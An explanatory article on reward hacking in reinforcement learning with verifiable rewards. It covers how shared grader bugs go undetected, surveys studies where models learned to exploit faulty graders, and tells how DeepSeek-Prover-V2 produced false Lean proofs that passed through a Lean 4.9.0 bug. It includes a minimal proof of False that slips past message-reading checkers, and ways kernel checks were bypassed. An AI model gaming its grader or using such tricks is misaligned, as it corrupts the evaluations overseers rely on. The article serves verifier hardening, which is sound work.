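# Independent verifier implementations as a defence against shared grader bugs in reinforcement learning evaluation

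## Why a held-out grader copied from the training grader inherits its bugs

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For a language model, the behaviour is text, such as an answer to a mathematics problem, a computer program or a formal proof. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the text automatically. It compares the final number in a response with an answer key, or runs the code in the response against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such checks and their errors, trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models are now trained this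 way.

A verifier, or grader, is a program or model that checks the policy's outputs. Accepting a wrong output is a false positive, and rejecting a correct one is a false negative. The training grader is the one whose verdicts serve as the reward. A held-out grader is used only to measure the policy, so that researchers can tell whether rising reward reflects rising skill or reward hacking, which means gaining reward by means that do not accomplish the intended task. A held-out grader built from the training grader's code cannot reveal this difference when the policy is exploiting a bug in that code.

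Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm, samples several responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the response's advantage. The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The grader's verdict is its only measure of correctness, so the algorithm amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

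The policy also doesn't need to read the grader's code to find a fault in it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes the grader as ordinary software, with the usual bugs, that parses outputs, extracts answers, compares values, runs tests and enforces time limits. Ray wrote a faulty arithmetic grader that credited the first number anywhere in a response, then had a simple search program try out response templates and keep those that earned reward. The search ended with an average reward of 0.967, while correctness measured by a stricter grader was 0.154. In a separate test, two queries to the faulty grader were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 trials. These results show that reward alone is enough to guide a search to a bug, but they are weak evidence of how fast a language model would find one in a carefully written grader, because Ray planted the bugs himself and drew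 the responses from a fixed pool.

### New questions, old bug

It is good practice to test a model on questions kept out of training, because memorised answers to the training questions don't help with new ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, from 60% of the text of each problem. Llama3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. A high score on MATH-500 from a model that has seen the problems may reflect recall.

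The same grader code checks every question, so a bug in it can affect new questions as well as old ones. If the grader accepts any response containing a certain word, that word will work on both. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) set up almost exactly this case in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers. A generator can produce such sums without limit, so the models saw new questions at every step. The researchers planted errors in an otherwise exact grader and tracked both the average reward it gave and the average reward an exact grader would have given.

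In one run the faulty grader also accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. The share of wrong answers it accepted, its false-positive rate, rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. By then almost every response in a group earned the same reward, so the advantages shrank towards zero and the true score stalled below the level an exact grader would have produced. In another run the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", and the true score fell almost to zero. The models had learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number presented as its output. None of these failures required a question to be repeated during training.

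Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, effectively ran a held-out evaluation with a copied grader. They trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and rewarded it with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with an incorrect beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. On test prompts, the grader accepted 99.4% of the trained model's responses although only 2.2% were correct, so testing on these prompts did not reveal the gap. The size of the gap shouldn't be taken as typical, because the researchers had made the exploit easy to find by starting the model from demonstrations of which 30% were already hacks.

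*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines why an exploit transfers so well from prompt to prompt. Its experiments used a grader that accepted the correct answer plus certain wrong strings, and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string while holding the overall false-positive rate fixed. At every learning rate where training converged, the trained model hacked more when more prompts shared a string. The effect vanished when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Ordinarily, all prompts share one set of parameters, so an update that makes a string more likely on one prompt can make it more likely on the others. A bug in grader code that all prompts share is the extreme case, because the same exploit is rewarded on every prompt.

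New tasks do protect against grader errors that are specific to the old tasks, such as gaps in their tests. A missing test inflates the reward only on its own task, so the inflation does not carry over to new tasks with sound tests. Gupta and Joshi report on Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which incomplete tests for short programming tasks raised the training reward by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy changed by 0.20. The false positives did not multiply over 800 steps of training.

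### When a false positive becomes exploitable

Many grader errors do little harm in training, and in their survey Gupta and Joshi mainly try to identify the harmful ones. They start with a distinction from Egashira and colleagues between random errors, which depend only on whether the response is correct, and systematic errors, which depend on some property of the question or response, such as a keyword or format.

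Suppose a grader errs at random, accepting a share f of wrong responses and rejecting a share m of correct ones. Wrong responses then receive an average reward of f, and correct ones receive 1 − m. Comparing responses within a group cancels the constant f, leaving the difference, J = 1 − f − m, as the learning signal. While J is above zero, correct responses still receive more reward on average, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% without flips. Other models and training settings were much less robust to such noise.

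A policy can learn to trigger a grader's systematic errors but not its random ones. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Two quantities from the arithmetic experiments predict the damage. The first is how often the trigger appears before training. The second is what Egashira and colleagues call conditional advantage, the average advantage an exact grader would give to responses that contain the trigger. If it is negative, the trigger tends to appear in worse responses, and rewarding it teaches the model to do the task worse. The "python" trigger reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With the opening word "Certainly", which the model placed in front of mostly sound reasoning, accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

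Gupta and Joshi add two conditions that concern the policy more than the grader. A model too weak to produce the trigger will never exploit the bug. Hacking takes hold most easily when honest reward is scarce, as on tasks the policy can rarely solve.

Checking the grader's accuracy before training therefore provides only limited assurance. Egashira and colleagues modified the grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it rejected those on one side. It then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but training produced worse results, apparently because the change encouraged the policy to answer consistently too high or too low. The evidence for this overall account is still narrow. Of the survey's 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and the clearest demonstrations come from planted errors on simple arithmetic.

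### How the copy comes about

Common training software makes it easy to use the same grader for training and evaluation. The example code in *PPO Example Architecture*, a documentation page for the language model training library verl, creates the training and validation reward functions from the same class, with one setting changed. Prime Intellect's *Overview* of its Verifiers library, in a version the company now marks as deprecated, describes a package that contains the questions, scoring rule and harness and is used for both training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide asks users to set aside some prompts for validation, which changes the questions but not the grader.

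There is a sound reason to share the code. With one grader on both sides, a gap between the training score and the validation score has to come from the questions, which makes overfitting easy to spot. Two graders with different standards would blur that comparison. The trouble starts when people read agreement between the two scores as evidence that the grader is right. OpenAI's own guidance on model graders, in OpenAI's *Graders*, recommends an outside comparison: a model that has hacked its grader will score well with the grader and badly with expert human evaluators. (OpenAI is withdrawing the feature.)

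### The overstatement in symbols

Let T = 1 when an output is truly correct and 0 when it is not. Let A = 1 when the training grader accepts the output, and B = 1 when the held-out grader accepts it. P stands for the share of the policy's outputs on the test questions. The held-out score and the true score each split into two parts:

P(B = 1) = P(B = 1, T = 1) + P(B = 1, T = 0)

P(T = 1) = P(B = 1, T = 1) + P(B = 0, T = 1)

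Subtracting one line from the other gives the amount by which the held-out score overstates the truth:

P(B = 1) − P(T = 1) = P(B = 1, T = 0) − P(B = 0, T = 1)

In words, the overstatement equals the false positives minus the false negatives, both as shares of all outputs.

Training pushes P(A = 1) upwards, and where hacking is the cheap way to do that, outputs with A = 1 and T = 0 multiply. Their effect on the held-out score depends on how many of them B accepts as well. Call that share s. If B runs the same code as A, the two verdicts coincide on every output and s equals 1. The rate of disagreement is then zero before training and remains zero afterwards, however much the policy hacks. (A grader with some randomness in it, such as a language model that samples its verdicts, will sometimes disagree with its own copy, but that noise carries no news of a bug.)

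In an invented example, a policy answers 1,000 test questions. Before training, it gets 400 right, and none of its wrong answers triggers the training grader's bug. After training, it gets 420 right, and 250 of its wrong answers trigger the bug. A held-out grader that shares the training grader's code accepts all 250. An independent grader accepts 50 of them, a share s of 0.2. Neither held-out grader makes any other mistakes.

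| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Shared grader reports | 40% | 67% | 27 points |
| Independent grader reports | 40% | 47% | 7 points |

An audit of the shared grader before training would have found no errors on any of the 1,000 answers. Even with the independent grader, the measured gain is more than three times the true one. The independent grader is more useful for identifying the 200 answers on which it and the training grader disagree. Running two implementations on the same inputs and inspecting every disagreement is called differential testing. Anyone who read a few of the 200 would see the trick and fix the grader, and could then look for the other 50.

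The score alone can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the independent grader also rejects 50 of the 420 correct answers, perhaps because of their format. Its score is then exactly 42%, which is correct even though 100 of its verdicts are wrong. The list of disagreements grows to 250, and the independent grader is wrong in 50 of them. Counting false positives and false negatives separately reveals this cancellation, but someone has to check which answers in at least a sample are correct.

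Moya and colleagues prove a result that generalises the case against the copy. Imagine two situations with the same prompts, grader, starting model and training algorithm. Every response the grader accepts is correct in the first situation, but some are wrong in the second. The grader returns the same verdicts in both, so the model is updated in the same way, and the complete training record (responses, verdicts, parameters, gradients) has the same probability distribution. An alarm that relies on the record alone therefore cannot go off more often in the second situation than in the first. The same argument applies to a held-out grader with the same code, because it only adds verdicts of the same kind. The proof does not cover a person who reads the responses, who may well notice that something is wrong by using knowledge of correctness from outside the grader.

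### What two graders can share

An independent implementation is a verifier written from the task specification without reusing the other verifier's code. Independence is a matter of degree, because two verifiers with no code in common can still depend on the same things. A shared bug is a defect that makes both verifiers give the same wrong verdict on the same output, and each layer they share can have its own kinds of bugs.

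| Shared layer | What both graders then get wrong |
|---|---|
| Specification | A requirement is missing or misstated, and both accept outputs that satisfy the wording and miss the purpose |
| Reference answers | An entry in the answer key is wrong, and both accept the wrong answer and reject the right one |
| Test cases | No test covers some input, and both accept programs that fail on it |
| Answer extraction | The code picks out the wrong part of a response, and both credit a number that was never the final answer |
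| Libraries | A parser or equality routine errs; for example, it silently keeps one of two conflicting entries, and neither grader sees the conflict |
| Runtime | A compiler, interpreter, proof assistant or processor returns a false result, and both build on it |
| Harness | The code that runs the output, collects results and reports a verdict mistakes printed text for a computed result, or a crash for a pass |

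The value of s therefore depends on the particular bug as much as on the pair of graders. Two graders with separate extraction code may disagree on a response that happens to open with the correct number, yet share every error in an answer key they both load. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) divides bugs in a similar way, using seven degraded verifiers that each corrupt exactly one stage of the reward pipeline.

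Rewriting the grader's code does not address the upper rows of the table. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, and a second grader that loads those references will repeat their errors. The specification is even harder to fix. *The Verification Horizon*, a study of rewards for coding models, treats every verifier as a proxy for what people intend and argues that this intent is inherently underspecified. Two graders that follow the same incomplete description will give the same verdicts on outputs that nobody wanted.

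The lower rows are easy to overlook because developers seldom write those layers of a grader themselves. A grader for formal proofs relies on a proof assistant, and in particular on its proof kernel, the small part that checks a finished proof. Version 4.9.0 of the proof assistant Lean accepted false proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so any grader running that version could have accepted them too. A grader for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor, relies on the timer and memory of the machine it runs on. Even when two graders share nothing listed in the table, their programmers may make the same mistake, so separate code is a reason to expect a lower s but doesn't guarantee it.

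Readers can seldom tell from published results which layers the training and evaluation graders shared. Gupta and Joshi recommend that authors report the identity, version and extraction settings of the training verifier, and name the evaluation grader separately. Extraction settings matter because, by their account, answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

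Every entry in the table is a defect in which the grader runs as written but returns a wrong verdict. Tampering is a different problem, in which a policy uses its access to alter the grader or the grader's surroundings. It calls for isolating the grader from the policy's outputs, however many implementations there are.

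## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the false proofs that Lean 4.9.0 let through

Automatic graders come closest to certainty when they check formal proofs, yet one of the best-documented cases of a model exploiting a grader's bug comes from this field. In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes proofs for the proof assistant Lean, in versions with 7 and 671 billion parameters (7B and 671B). At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek published with it proved nothing. Lean 4.9.0 reported no problems with them, and DeepSeek's checker treated that as success. People outside the company worked out most of this within days in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server that Andy Jiang started with a post about the model's results.

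### How Lean turns a script into a theorem

Lean users state a theorem in a formal language and then write a proof script, a sequence of commands called tactics that each simplify the goal or finish part of it. In a step called elaboration, Lean's front end runs the script and builds a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in a small logical language. Lean's proof kernel then checks the term. Only accepted terms enter the environment, the store of definitions and theorems that later proofs can use. Users don't have to trust the tactics, because the proof kernel rejects the faulty term that a faulty tactic produces.

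A user can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`. Lean fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. Lean still adds the theorem, but warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. Lean's reference manual describes three other axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`) as important to how people do mathematics in Lean. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and for a finished proof the list should contain no axioms other than those three.

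DeepSeek seems to have relied on Lean's messages instead. Huajian Xin had worked on the previous model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and on early preparations for V2. He said in Jiang's thread that the V1.5 checker relied on warning messages and that V2 should use the same mechanism. The checker sent each candidate proof to Lean through a REPL, a program that submits code and returns whatever Lean prints. A proof passed if Lean returned no error and no sorry warning.

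### Thirteen extra problems

The first version of DeepSeek's paper reported that the 671B model proved 88.9% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection of mostly competition problems. It also reported that the model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates.

The paper then described an unexpected finding under the heading of skill discovery by reinforcement learning. The 7B model, in a mode that writes the proof without reasoning first, had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model missed, which raised the combined total to 62. DeepSeek noticed that the small model often used Cardinal.toNat, which converts the size of a set into a natural number, and a related lemma. The large model used neither. DeepSeek took this for a technique that helped with problems about finite sizes.

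In hindsight, the paper's figures were suspicious. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 7B model solved 23 PutnamBench problems without reasoning and only 11 with it. The 671B model solved 16 without reasoning. Yet the same 7B configuration, without reasoning, had the lowest score of the four combinations of size and mode on ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, at 24.7%. This pattern could also come from a real specialised skill, but it was a reason to read the 13 proofs closely.

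### How outsiders found the fault

On 1 May 2025 Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the 7B model, pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a result that would finish the current goal. The proofs otherwise seemed to establish nothing of substance. Jason Rute, a researcher in automated theorem proving, noticed that one of them did not use most of its theorem's assumptions. He suspected either a badly stated problem or a faulty checker.

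Marco Dos Santos ran that proof through the Kimina Lean Server, a proof-checking service, which classed it as valid only if gaps were allowed. Then Auguste Poiroux checked all of DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.9.0 with LeanInteract, a tool he maintains. He found no problems and guessed that DeepSeek had just made a mistake in its appendix. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone pointed to a released proof that a failed `apply?` had left incomplete.

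Poiroux unintentionally tested whether a second grader would help. His code was separate from DeepSeek's, but it also used a REPL on Lean 4.9.0 and accepted a proof if no errors were reported. Both graders therefore shared a bug in the software they ran on.

The release contained 439 miniF2F proofs, 217 for test problems and 222 for validation problems. A text search found `apply?` in only one, for the validation problem of showing that n non-negative numbers with product 1 have a sum of at least n. The script relied on the general inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but had `apply?` in place of a proof of that inequality. The two proofs in the appendix bring the number of known cases to three. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) also reports at least three.

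The first press coverage made the damage sound wider than it was. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, who relayed a suggestion from the Lean chat that the PutnamBench proofs were nonsense and concealed an implicit sorry. The description was fair for the two printed proofs, which came from the 7B model. DeepSeek had not yet published the 671B model's 49 proofs, which did much better when checked later.

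### How the error message disappeared

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the three proofs to a few lines that reproduce the fault. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, shortened them further:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

False is a proposition that has no proof, so Lean should reject this theorem or at least warn about a gap. Lean 4.9.0 printed suggestions from `apply?` but no error or warning. Zhu traced the silence through Lean's source code:

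1. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, which prevents certain paradoxes. The expression `Type _` leaves its level open, so the proof acquires a level that appears nowhere in the theorem's statement. Lean forbids this. Cardinal.toNat causes the same problem when nothing in the proof settles which universe its cardinal belongs to.
2. The tactic `apply?` finds nothing that finishes the goal. It prints partial suggestions and closes the goal with a hidden sorry, which spares a human user an error message on a goal they are still working on.
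3. The tactic marks this sorry as synthetic, a label for placeholders that Lean inserts after an error. Code that creates a synthetic sorry is supposed to log an error first, and `apply?` did not.
4. Lean then detects the forbidden universe level and raises an error. The text of the error includes the synthetic sorry, and Lean doesn't display errors of that kind, because the user should already have seen the original one.
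5. The undisplayed error still stops elaboration. Lean never reaches the step that sends the theorem to the proof kernel, adds it to the environment and prints the sorry warning.

Neither `apply?` nor a stray universe level is enough alone to hide the failure. In the same version of Lean, a bare `apply?` on False produces the usual warning, and a stray universe level without the synthetic sorry produces a visible error. Together they also hide other errors in a script. Monticone found an unreported error just before the `apply?` in one of the appendix proofs.

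Participants disagreed about how serious this was. Rute at first called it a soundness bug, meaning a fault that lets the proof kernel accept something false. Patrick Massot objected that the kernel had never accepted anything, and Rute withdrew the term. Morrison showed that a later proof that uses `f` fails because `f` does not exist, and classed the fault as a user-interface bug. She argued that any automatic grader should check that the theorem it credits is in the environment. Rute replied that people would keep skipping such checks until Lean offered robust, easy-to-use grading tools. The two positions are compatible, because Lean's logic was intact but a grader that read only messages could still be made to accept a proof of False.

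### Which checks noticed

Over the following days, members of the community tried the common ways of checking a Lean proof on these examples.

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build with `lake build` | Lean's errors and warnings | Missed it on 4.9.0, even when set to fail on any warning |
| lean4checker | Compiled theorems, replayed through the proof kernel | Missed it on 4.9.0 |
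| `#print axioms` | The axioms behind a named theorem | Caught it on 4.9.0: unknown constant |
| Course autograder | A submission compared with a reference file | Caught it: declaration not found on 4.9.0, sorry on 4.15.0 |
| SafeVerify | Compiled theorems compared with required statements, plus their axioms | Caught it on 4.9.0: theorem not found |
| Kimina Lean Server | Lean's messages and a scan for sorry | Caught one proof in 2025, missed a similar one in 2026 |
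| Lean 4.13.0 or later | Lean's own messages | Prints the missing messages for this form of the bug |

The failure of lean4checker is the most instructive. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary addressed to DeepSeek, calls it the gold standard in general. It reads the compiled file and runs the theorems in it through the proof kernel again, which exposes any that were added to the environment without a proper check. Here the false theorem had never entered the environment, so the compiled file did not contain it, and lean4checker found nothing wrong and exited normally. A separately written proof kernel working from the same file would have missed it for the same reason. A more independent kernel does not help if the harness does not check that the expected theorem is in the file.

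The autograder and SafeVerify do check for missing theorems. Rob Lewis wrote the autograder for students' homework. It compares a submission with an instructor's file and fails the student if a required theorem is missing. SafeVerify, by a pseudonymous developer called GasStationManager, builds on lean4checker. It compares the submission with a file that states each theorem with sorry in place of the proof. The submission must contain every required theorem, with the same statement and no axioms beyond the standard three. Wieser (2025), in *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, had asked for the axiom check as an option in lean4checker itself, but a check limited to the theorems in the compiled file would still not have detected that a required theorem was missing.

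The command `#print axioms` is normally used to reveal `sorryAx`, but here it exposed the bug by reporting that no theorem with the given name existed. A grader that only searched the output for `sorryAx` would have passed the proof.

Newer versions had a different weakness. On Lean 4.19.0, Thomas Zhu found that a theorem with a stray universe level and an ordinary `sorry` caused a build error, but `#print axioms` reported that it depended on no axioms. Since the build had missed the related fault on 4.9.0, Zhu's stopgap was to run both checks, though he doubted that this would catch the next such bug.

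The Kimina server's mixed record probably reflects the Lean version it runs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) used the released 7B model to search for proofs. One proof, for a 1997 Putnam problem, fell back on `apply?` when two other tactics failed. It compiled and passed the server's scan for sorry, but an added axiom check revealed sorryAx, and the proof no longer compiled once the researchers removed the `apply?` branch. They attribute the case to the same bug in Lean 4.9.0. However, `#print axioms` could list sorryAx only if the theorem was in the environment, and the theorems in the three false proofs of 2025 were never added to it.

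Stricter checks also flagged a correct proof. When David Xu ran `#print axioms` on all 439 released proofs, Lean reported two as unknown constants. One was the false proof. The other was correct but relied on heavy computation and needed about 17.8 GB of memory, more than his laptop had. The two errors looked the same in the output, so someone had to investigate to tell them apart. SafeVerify also could not finish compiling the correct proof on a small machine, but passed it on a larger one.

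### The price of a newer Lean

Upgrading to Lean 4.13.0 would have fixed this form of the bug, but not a variant that Zhu found. Version 4.13.0, which came out months before DeepSeek's release, moved the check for stray universe levels to a later step, so the theorem enters the environment and the sorry warning appears. Zhu's variant used a different kind of definition and still worked in May 2025. The developers fixed it for version 4.20.0, which is why *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes the bug as present in all versions before 4.20.0.

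But Lean and its mathematical library change quickly, and proofs written for one version often fail on another. A participant, RexWang, ran the released miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.19.0, which rejected 73 of them, about one in six. Most failed because library theorems had been renamed. Others failed because of changes in how Lean reads expressions, tactics that no longer worked, or memory limits, and seven passed with a higher recursion limit. Scoring the proofs on the new version without checking the rejections would have lowered the share of miniF2F problems solved from 90% to 75%, almost entirely because of false negatives.

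Adapting the checker to the old version of Lean worked better. GasStationManager ported SafeVerify to 4.9.0 and ran it overnight on DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs. SafeVerify rejected the false proof and, once the memory problem was resolved, accepted all the others. This grader kept the language and library that the proofs were written for and changed only the test for whether a theorem had been proved.

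### What DeepSeek corrected

Later papers credit the 671B model with 47 PutnamBench problems instead of 49. Lin, Tang and colleagues use the lower figure in *Goedel-Prover-V2* when they compare their model with it. The drop came from mistakes in two of the formal problem statements, not from the `apply?` bug. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on all 49 proofs, and they all passed. He then read them alongside the informal solutions and found that the mistakes made the two formal problems much easier than the real ones. After he sent DeepSeek corrected statements, the count stood at 47 of 657.

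SafeVerify could not find those two errors because it takes the benchmark's statements as given. The revised version of DeepSeek's paper, which appeared by early August 2025, gives a similar example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One problem's assumptions contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the model could prove the conclusion without solving the problem.

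According to participants in Jiang's thread who compared the two versions, DeepSeek also acknowledged in the revision that the 7B model had used the `apply?` bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It is unclear how many of the 13 extra problems the model had really solved. DeepSeek also removed the false miniF2F proof from its download and lowered one entry in its table of validation results from 18 out of 18 to 17. The headline figure of 88.9% came from the test problems and did not change.

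It is less clear which model wrote the false miniF2F proof. According to the revised paper, the exploit was absent from the 671B model's outputs. GasStationManager pointed out that the table with the corrected entry lists problems solved by the 671B model, which suggests that this model had also produced a false proof. But according to the first version of the paper, DeepSeek collected the validation proofs during training and ran the finished 671B model only on the problems still unsolved. It solved two more, neither in the category that lost a proof. The training process used a 7B prover to fill in the steps of larger proofs, so a small model may have written the faulty step.

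The bug also affected other groups' comparisons. *Prover Agent* (2025), which builds a proof-writing system around existing models, took its DeepSeek figures from the revised paper and reran the smaller Goedel-Prover-V2 model to get a reliable baseline.

### Whether training taught the exploit

The 7B model probably learned the trick in training, but nobody outside DeepSeek has confirmed this. DeepSeek's original heading credited reinforcement learning, but the 13 extra solutions came from the mode without reasoning, which DeepSeek trained by expert iteration. In that method, the model attempts many problems, trains on the proofs the checker accepts, and then tries again. Reinforcement learning came later and, as far as the paper describes it, applied to the mode with reasoning.

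Although expert iteration doesn't calculate advantages, it depends on the grader just as heavily, because a false proof that passes becomes an example for the model to imitate. If DeepSeek's training checker read messages the way Xin described, any early proof that combined `apply?` with a stray universe level would have entered the training data as a success.

Some evidence supports this account. Xin had seen no `apply?` in the proofs generated by V1.5, whose checker worked the same way. Zhu first thought the two ingredients had appeared together by accident, but changed his mind after noticing that the 7B model introduced `Cardinal.toNat` into problems where there was no reason to use it.

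Rute raised the best objection, arguing that a model that had mastered a trick able to prove anything should use it everywhere, yet only one of the 439 released miniF2F proofs did. Leni Aniva, who develops another interface to Lean, suggested that the model had not trained long enough to use the trick widely. The model may also have been slower to adopt it because it requires two ingredients, and `apply?` without the stray universe level usually triggers the warning and fails. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require the training logs, or at least counts of such proofs from successive rounds of training.

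The practical advice from the incident does not depend on the answer. In a reply to Rute's list, GasStationManager urged labs to use the safest available proof checking in the training loop and accept the loss of speed, since a later fix cannot recover the computing time already used. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also recommends using the strictest available verification in the reward, running patched versions of Lean, and checking the `#print axioms` output.

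## Independent proof checkers for Lean

DeepSeek's false theorems never reached Lean's proof kernel, so a more careful harness was enough to catch them. When the kernel has a bug, the grader needs a second program that can check the same proof. Formal proof is better suited to independent checking than most tasks are. A finished proof term contains every step of the argument, so a checker doesn't have to find the proof, rerun the tactics behind it or decide whether an answer is close enough.

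The tool lean4export writes Lean's definitions, theorems and proof terms to a data file that any program implementing Lean's logic can check. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book on how such a program works, lists its main parts as names, universe levels, expressions, declarations, an environment that maps names to declarations, and functions for manipulating expressions. Lean's reference manual lists a "small, independently-implementable logical kernel" among the project's aims.

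Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for an independent checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper on Mario Carneiro's checker, argues that soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong, and so wrote few tests. A second programmer working from a description of the logic may think of the case the first one missed.

### From replay to a second proof kernel

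The tools that people use to recheck Lean proofs differ in how much of Lean they reuse.

| Tool | What it shares with Lean | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | Proof kernel, compiled files | Theorems that entered the environment unchecked | Proof kernel bugs, missing theorems, altered statements |
| SafeVerify | Proof kernel, compiled files | The same, plus missing theorems, altered statements and extra axioms | Proof kernel bugs |
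| Comparator without nanoda | Proof kernel, exporter | The same, plus doctored compiled files and tampering during the build | Proof kernel bugs that survive export |
| lean4lean | The proof kernel's algorithms, translated into Lean | Slips in the C++ code that the translation did not copy | Mistakes that the translation did copy |
| nanoda | Lean's logic, exporter | Bugs in Lean's proof kernel | Its own bugs, and errors in the export |

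None of the five can catch a flaw in Lean's logic or a theorem statement that means the wrong thing.

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For honest attempts, lean4checker is a good safeguard. But it assumes the compiled files it reads are validly formatted, so an attacker could craft an invalid file to get past it. Lean code can also perform arbitrary actions while it builds, and if it compromises the machine, later checks run there can't be trusted.

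SafeVerify compares a submission's compiled files with a trusted file of theorem statements. Rute (2025) showed why a grader needs this trusted file. If a submission redefines the plus sign, an equation that looks false can pass the build, lean4checker and the axiom listing, because it is true under the new definition. SafeVerify also rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, it does not check for keywords such as `implemented_by`, which tell Lean to run different code from that in the definition.

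Comparator adds protection against the submission's own code. The problem setter writes a challenge file containing the theorem statement and lists the axioms a solution may use. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, which limits what its code can change on the machine, and exports the result. Using the export, it checks that every declaration the statement relies on matches the challenge file and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, then replays the proof through Lean's proof kernel. According to the tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the developers avoid loading compiled files because Lean maps them directly into memory, which a sophisticated attacker could exploit. Comparator can optionally check the proof with nanoda too, so that a false proof would have to pass both checkers.

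Carneiro's lean4lean is a separate program, but much of it is a translation of Lean's C++ proof kernel. *Checker "lean4lean"*, a page on Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares checkers, warns that it probably shares bugs with the original and is "not really an independent implementation". lean4lean also runs on Lean's own compiler. Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, differs more from the original kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* says that it takes a different implementation approach and works from Lean's exported data.

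Even nanoda has to accept some of the export's contents without checking them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a Rust checker that recalculates certain facts about inductive types instead of relying on the export for them. Checkers with different names can share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda, so a grader that ran both would gain little independence.

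### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, Lean's developers released two emergency fixes for the proof kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin had found the first bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process. The bug did not affect Comparator.

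Comparator did not stop the second. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple rule, applied repeatedly to any positive whole number, eventually leads to 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix within about an hour and also published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

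The bug was in how the proof kernel handled inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. One such type can appear inside another's definition. To process the nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, which omits any parameter that the original type's fields never mention. The kernel therefore never checked the argument supplied for that parameter, and Kumar's proof put an ill-typed expression there. Lean's front end does check that argument, so the exploit needs a metaprogram, meaning Lean code that constructs a declaration and sends it directly to the kernel. A policy that writes whole Lean files could produce such a metaprogram unless the grader forbids metaprograms.

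The checkers' results depended on what each shared with Lean. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same fault to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean's own proof kernel accepted the proof on replay. Comparator was vulnerable for the same reason, and so was lean4lean, whose code for inductive types is a port of Lean's.

The current version of nanoda did not have the bug, but a version one week older accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated bug. The older version checked the expression that Lean's proof kernel skipped, but when an expression extracted a field from a structure, it did not check the name of the structure's type. Kumar's proof put an expression with the wrong type name in the place that Lean's kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported Lean's.

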